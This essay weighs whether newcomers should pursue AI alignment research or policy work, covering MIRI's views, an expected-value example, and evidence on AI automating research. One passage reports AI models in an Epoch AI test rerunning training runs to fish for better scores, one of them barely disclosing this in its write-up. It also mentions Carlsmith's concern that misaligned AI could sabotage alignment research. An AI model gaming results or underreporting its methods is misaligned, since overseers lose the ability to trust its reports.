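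He found little support for the argument that a recruit might steer a lab's decisions. Many of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left, and he thought commercial incentives had won. He used to believe that a lab was the best place to gain experience, until a coworker pointed out labs' high hiring bar. Anyone a lab hires for machine learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere, and labs offer little mentoring. This is a good reply to engineers with a job offer, but it does not help newcomers who are not yet good enough to get one and need somewhere to learn.

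The remaining argument is that if a careful person turns down the job, a less careful one will take it. Rogero answered that this holds only if the careful person would improve safety without speeding up capabilities and had nothing better to do elsewhere. He thought policy work was better, because many policymakers were privately worried and a crisis could change politics quickly.

A commenter asked how anyone would align the leading AI systems if the labs had no alignment researchers. Rogero replied that if outsiders wrote a flawless alignment manual, the labs' other engineers could probably use it, but he did not think the outsiders would have time to write one unless the labs stopped scaling. It is also unclear how well outsiders could do the work without the newest models. Access to those models gave the labs an advantage in the research he had praised.

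His own suggestions began with policy and technical governance, which he called the most urgent and neglected areas. He named MIRI, the AI Futures Project, Palisade, RAND, NIST and the government AI safety institutes. For people who already had machine learning skills and wanted to reduce the risk a little, he listed independent technical groups, including METR, Apollo Research, Timaeus, Redwood and ARC. These suggestions left room for a career in alignment research, though he advised everyone to avoid organisations explicitly trying to build AGI.

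Rogero confirmed this in a comment from about the spring of 2026. "I support many forms of alignment work," he wrote, adding that he expected most approaches to fail but still thought them worth exploring. He thought that much of interpretability would do little to advance capabilities and was probably worth doing on balance. He opposed research that he considered to be capabilities work labeled as safety, especially attempts to automate AI research.

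### Advice for people who try anyway

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, an essay by tsvibt on the Alignment Forum, similarly mixes discouragement with help. In it, tsvibt cites about a decade of attempts at the problem and some mentoring as credentials, and mentions no position at MIRI. The essay is close to Yudkowsky's view but is not a MIRI statement.

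tsvibt does not especially think readers should try. The problem may be harder than anything humanity has ever done, stopping capabilities research matters more, and human intelligence amplification is a better investment. But many people say they want to help, so the essay tells them how.

The most concrete advice is a game called Builder/Breaker. A researcher takes a complete proposal for a safe and useful AGI and looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work. The essay suggests breaking about five proposals, then inventing one or two and breaking those too, and doing this five or ten times as often as seems natural. It recommends complete proposals because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another part of the design. It also advises beginners to learn what earlier researchers found but accept as few of their assumptions as possible.

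Researchers who work on the important problems also find less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators, because those problems are hard to explain to outsiders. tsvibt advises people to keep the option of leaving, and would rather they openly decided that the personal sacrifice was too great than took a loosely related job and convinced themselves that it addressed the core problem.

Duleba (2026), who wrote MIRI's case for a halt, announced in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that she had begun working full time on technical alignment research on 1 January. She had left MIRI on good terms around the same time. Despite a strong background in computer science and software, she had spent more of the year studying than producing new ideas. She was learning from John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on "natural abstractions", the question of whether different minds tend to arrive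 at the same basic concepts.

A reader was surprised, having understood MIRI to mean that alignment had a chance only if there was a pause. Duleba replied that MIRI had never stopped doing alignment research, and that the world would still need a technical solution after a halt. She had changed careers partly because she had too little to do after the launch of MIRI's book and preferred mathematical work to communications. Her choice shows that a person can accept the case for a halt and still decide to do research, though it is not MIRI's advice.

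### What MIRI offers newcomers now

MIRI's own openings are mostly outside technical alignment research. In December 2025, it advertised mainly for people to work on communications, trying out new ways of presenting its ideas to a wider audience. Technically minded newcomers have more to gain from its technical governance team, which offers staff posts and an eight-week fellowship that has paid $1,200 a week. The team's researchers also mentor people through programmes such as MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced ones. A newcomer could learn research skills through any of these routes, but would probably use them on governance rather than alignment.

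In 2025 and 2026, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have simply told newcomers to stay out of alignment research. Yudkowsky's call to "back off and augment" comes closest, but he addressed it to humanity as a whole. The main statements fall into three groups, with several speakers in more than one.

| | Who and when | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | Yudkowsky and Soares, personal views reported by MIRI, 2024 | Humanity should enhance human intelligence before it attempts alignment |
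| | Rogero, under his own name, 2025 | Do not work at a frontier lab, even on safety |
| | tsvibt, no stated MIRI role | Stopping capabilities research and enhancing human intelligence are better uses of effort |
| Redirection | MIRI, 2022 and 2024 | Apply to Redwood if MIRI's own research is not a good fit |
| | Rogero, 2025 | Consider policy and technical governance first, then independent technical groups |
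| Conditional encouragement | MIRI, 2022 | Post new alignment ideas, and MIRI will help fund any with a shred of hope |
| | Yudkowsky, personal view, 2022 | Keep trying, but do not pretend that success is likely |
| | Rogero, personal comment, about 2026 | Many kinds of alignment work are worth exploring, though most will fail |

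## Whether the conclusion carries over to one person's career

MIRI was comparing plans for humanity as a whole when it ranked policy above research. Someone choosing a career needs to estimate how much their own work would change the outcome. A single able person may make an unusually large difference to a plan with a 1% chance of success, while a promising plan may already have all the people it can use.

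### A worked example

Let p be the chance that governments impose a halt, s2 the chance that researchers solve alignment given a halt, and s1 the chance that they solve it without one. Leaving aside everything else that could go right or wrong, the chance of a good outcome is

p·s2 + (1 − p)·s1

Suppose p = 0.05, s2 = 0.5 and s1 = 0.01. These figures are invented, but they are roughly as pessimistic as MIRI's views. The total chance of a good outcome is 0.025 + 0.0095 = 0.0345. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the case where a halt happens, so the halt looks like the better plan.

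Even so, policy is the better career only for someone who can raise p about twice as much as they could raise s1. Raising p by a small amount raises the total by 0.49 times that amount, because a halt replaces a 1% chance with a 50% chance. Raising s1 by the same amount raises the total by 0.95 times that amount, because there will very probably be no halt.

MIRI's strategy supports career advice only if a typical researcher barely raises s1. If a career in policy would raise p by one in a million, a research career would match it by raising s1 by about half that much. If typical research raises s1 by only one in ten million, policy is about five times better. MIRI has reason to believe something like this because it thinks most of the field avoids the hard part of the problem, but that reason may not apply to a particular researcher. It's also far from obvious that a typical newcomer to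 policy changes the chance of a worldwide treaty by much, and nobody has measured either effect.

MIRI's pessimism does matter to the calculation, because it affects the gap between s2 and s1. If someone thinks alignment has a 50% chance of success without a halt and a 75% chance with one, raising p by one percentage point raises the overall chance of success by only 0.25 points. For that person, policy work has to raise p almost four times as much as research raises s1 to add as much to the overall chance of success.

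Research can also raise s2. Slow, foundational work might be useless if AI arrives in five years but valuable if a halt gives people decades to build on it. In the extreme case where it adds nothing to s1, its value is p times what it adds to s2, so it becomes six times as valuable if p rises from 0.05 to 0.3. A successful campaign for a halt would then make such research a better career than it is now. An s2 of 0.5 already assumes that competent researchers will be around to use the extra time.

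### The price of training first

Most newcomers need training before they can contribute. If each year brings a 10% chance that new human researchers stop mattering, either because AI does the work or because it is too late, the chance that they still matter after two years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two years of training therefore lose 19% of the possible benefit, and four years lose 34%. This loss is moderate, since two years of training are worthwhile if they make the person's later work at least 23% more valuable, and four years if they make it at least 52% more valuable.

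If the chance is 30% each year, two years of training forfeits 51% and four years forfeits 76%. A four-year PhD would then have to make someone more than four times as useful to make up for the loss, which seems unlikely unless they could do almost nothing without it.

A law degree or an apprenticeship in government loses value in the same way if policy work stops mattering at the same time as technical research. So this is mainly a reason to start contributing early in either field. A halt would allow more time, so a long PhD is partly a bet that a halt happens or that AI progress is slower than expected.

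### How much of the research AI can do

At a 10% annual chance, there are even odds that new researchers still matter in mid-2033. At 30%, that date is about the end of 2028. Several measurements from October and November 2026 offer evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

AI is improving very quickly on tasks with checkable answers. METR's original chart showed that the length of task frontier models could complete was doubling every four months. In November, METR updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

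In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well AI models choose experiments and interpret results, separately from how well they code. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or defending a model against adversarial prompts. A separate, fixed AI agent wrote all the code. They compared each model with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, who worked with the same coding agent. To reach comparable scores, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about 30 times as much.

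Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. When they put the trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, which is about what the 30% figure implies. They call the substitution naive, with good reason. Judged only on the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, the models' scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The tasks also came with a fixed problem, a score and quick feedback.

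Models did much worse when they had to come up with the idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test that gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by reusing older ideas, and Claude Fable 5 found nothing that worked. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still fell short of it. The test covered only one research problem, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it is closer to what a scientist does than most benchmarks are.

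According to Newsroom America, models showed a similar weakness on the judgement tasks in METR's update. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic has tested judgement about safety research with a benchmark called TASTE, in which models predict which of two proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

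AI already seems to contribute a good deal to research inside the labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), took the assessment as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

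Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the companies' data differently. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI measured on its real internal work, and 41 times longer than Google did.

Together, the results make 10% a year look low for someone who plans to run well-defined experiments. It may be about right for someone who chooses problems or notices that a whole approach is confused. MIRI thinks alignment most needs this second kind of work, which has no score to optimise and no quick feedback.

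AI labour could also help alignment. Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, that human researchers alone may be too slow and that AI systems could do a great deal of skilled work quickly. He thinks the hard part is telling good research from bad, which is easier for experiments than for conceptual arguments. A misaligned AI might also sabotage the work. He hopes that automating experiments first would make conceptual research easier to automate safely.

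Owen and Bye illustrate what the checking involves. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them. If Carlsmith is right, people who can catch this kind of behavior will be most valuable around the time AI takes over most of the research, which is another reason to learn quickly. If Yudkowsky is right that people cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, automation would mostly increase the amount of work they misjudge.

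### Research that may do harm

The example so far assumes that research cannot make things worse. But research that speeds up AI can lower s1 by leaving everyone else less time, or lower p by bringing about dangerous systems before governments act. Rogero advised against lab jobs partly for these reasons. Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the same criticism of much of the field in *What just happened?*.

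Ngo's history starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers developed. At OpenAI, several people motivated by alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded DeepMind to take large language models seriously. For its first paper, Anthropic built a general assistant so that there would be something to align. Ngo argues that in each case people found a safety reason for work that a far-sighted capabilities researcher would also have chosen.

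Paul Christiano, who helped develop the feedback method, has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. Ngo answers by citing OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to one more than a hundred times larger trained on examples. Beth Barnes of METR pointed out that this comparison probably makes the small model look better than it is, because it was trained to please raters. The history is still fairly strong evidence against the idea that a job with "alignment" in the title must be safe. It is less relevant to a newcomer who studies theory at a university, and Ngo does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

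Ngo is also suspicious of calculations like the one above. He compares a person who reasons about their marginal effect on AI to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. There are so many possible scenarios that anyone can find one in which the job they want looks useful. He would rather people choose as if they were also choosing for many others. That can still mean doing research, and he recommends work aimed at deep scientific understanding. He is hopeful about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks, although MIRI has largely moved on from it.

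One commenter thought this would be hard to live by. Their group had noticed several ways to improve language models in early 2023, kept quiet about them and worked on theory instead. The group got almost no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money.

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours is more favourable to the field. Its *AI safety technical research* says that for people who suit the work, it "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do". It also warns that the work carries a real risk of doing harm and that researchers disagree strongly about which work is harmful. 80,000 Hours' advice on jobs at frontier labs, which it revised in 2024, is "it's complicated". It recommends considering roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, where better models and colleagues may help, and avoiding most others. It gives little weight to the argument that someone else would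 take the job anyway, because the person a company picks is usually better at the job than the runner-up.

### Places, applicants and morale

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, which includes policy, grew from about 100 people to 500. Both numbers are still small for a problem of this size, but a newcomer can no longer assume that policy is the neglected option just because it was in 2022.

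Getting in is difficult. *Where do MATS alumni go?* puts a cohort at MATS, the research fellowship, at about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure is encouraging for someone with an offer, but it does not show the odds of getting one, and the programme picks people who might well have found such jobs without it. A 2025 survey of alumni is also skewed because successful people were more likely to be among the 123 who chose to answer.

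Rejected applicants rarely appear in such figures. One of them left a cybersecurity job in 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and spent a year on a grant learning to do alignment research. They later wrote that safety organisations were now telling them of 400 to 700 applications for each post. Most people apply for many posts, so their chance of eventually getting one is better than those numbers suggest, but the writer worried about permanent unemployment. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the difficulty to a shortage of managers, which money alone would not quickly fix.

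MIRI's critics also complain that its pessimism has demoralised able young people who might otherwise have done good research. The usual reply is that people should do what they think will work, and that MIRI could hardly recommend a plan it expected to fail. That is a fair defence of MIRI, but it doesn't settle whether its pessimism discouraged good researchers. The field's technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so "Death with Dignity" did not stop the field from growing. That growth doesn't show how many people stayed away or whether they would have done good research, and no one seems to have surveyed them.

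Some people did change their minds. In 2022, one writer on the EA Forum urged most early-career effective altruists to give technical research a serious try for a few months. The writer argued that people should start with the career that would matter most if they turned out to be very good at it, and drop it only on good evidence. In May 2023, the same writer added a note withdrawing the conclusion. The writer now thought that governance was more tractable and alignment less so, and that most people should go into governance unless they had outlier research talent or were an unusually good fit for something else. The note does not mention MIRI. The writer kept the original reasoning but changed the estimates, much as someone might change p and s1 in the example.

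### How the answer depends on the person

MIRI's further premise is weakest for people with exceptional mathematical talent. A rough test of that talent, suggested by 80,000 Hours, is whether someone could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. However, there are few theory jobs outside universities, and mathematics is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest, because a computer can check the answers. Good judgement about which theorem would help is therefore a more secure advantage than skill at proving a given one. Someone with that judgement has a good case for doing research even if they accept most of what MIRI believes, particularly if their work would still be useful after a halt.

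Strong software engineers need less time to train, so they can start sooner. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably interview a person who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. An Anthropic hiring manager wanted someone who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. These tests are several years old, and AI agents can now do much of that coding. Engineers have an advantage if they can also design experiments and recognize false results. An engineer who would need four years to become useful should probably look at technical governance first, since it can use the skills they already have.

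A person who works well with officials, writes clearly and can tolerate slow institutions may well move p more than twice as far as they would move s1. They don't need to become a researcher first. 80,000 Hours notes that governance work often benefits from technical training, but the forum writer accepted a reader's objection that spending months teaching oneself machine learning could set a policy career back. Most policy jobs probably require only enough knowledge to follow the arguments.

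Income can outweigh all of these considerations. Safety researchers at companies and well-funded nonprofits earn good salaries, and 80,000 Hours uses the 2020 median of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area as its benchmark. The difficulty is supporting oneself in the years before getting such a job. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200 and provides free housing, which may suit a recent graduate but be impossible for a parent with a mortgage. Someone in that position could keep a normal job for three or four days a week and test their research ability on the others. They would learn more slowly, but they would still have an income if research turned out not to suit them.
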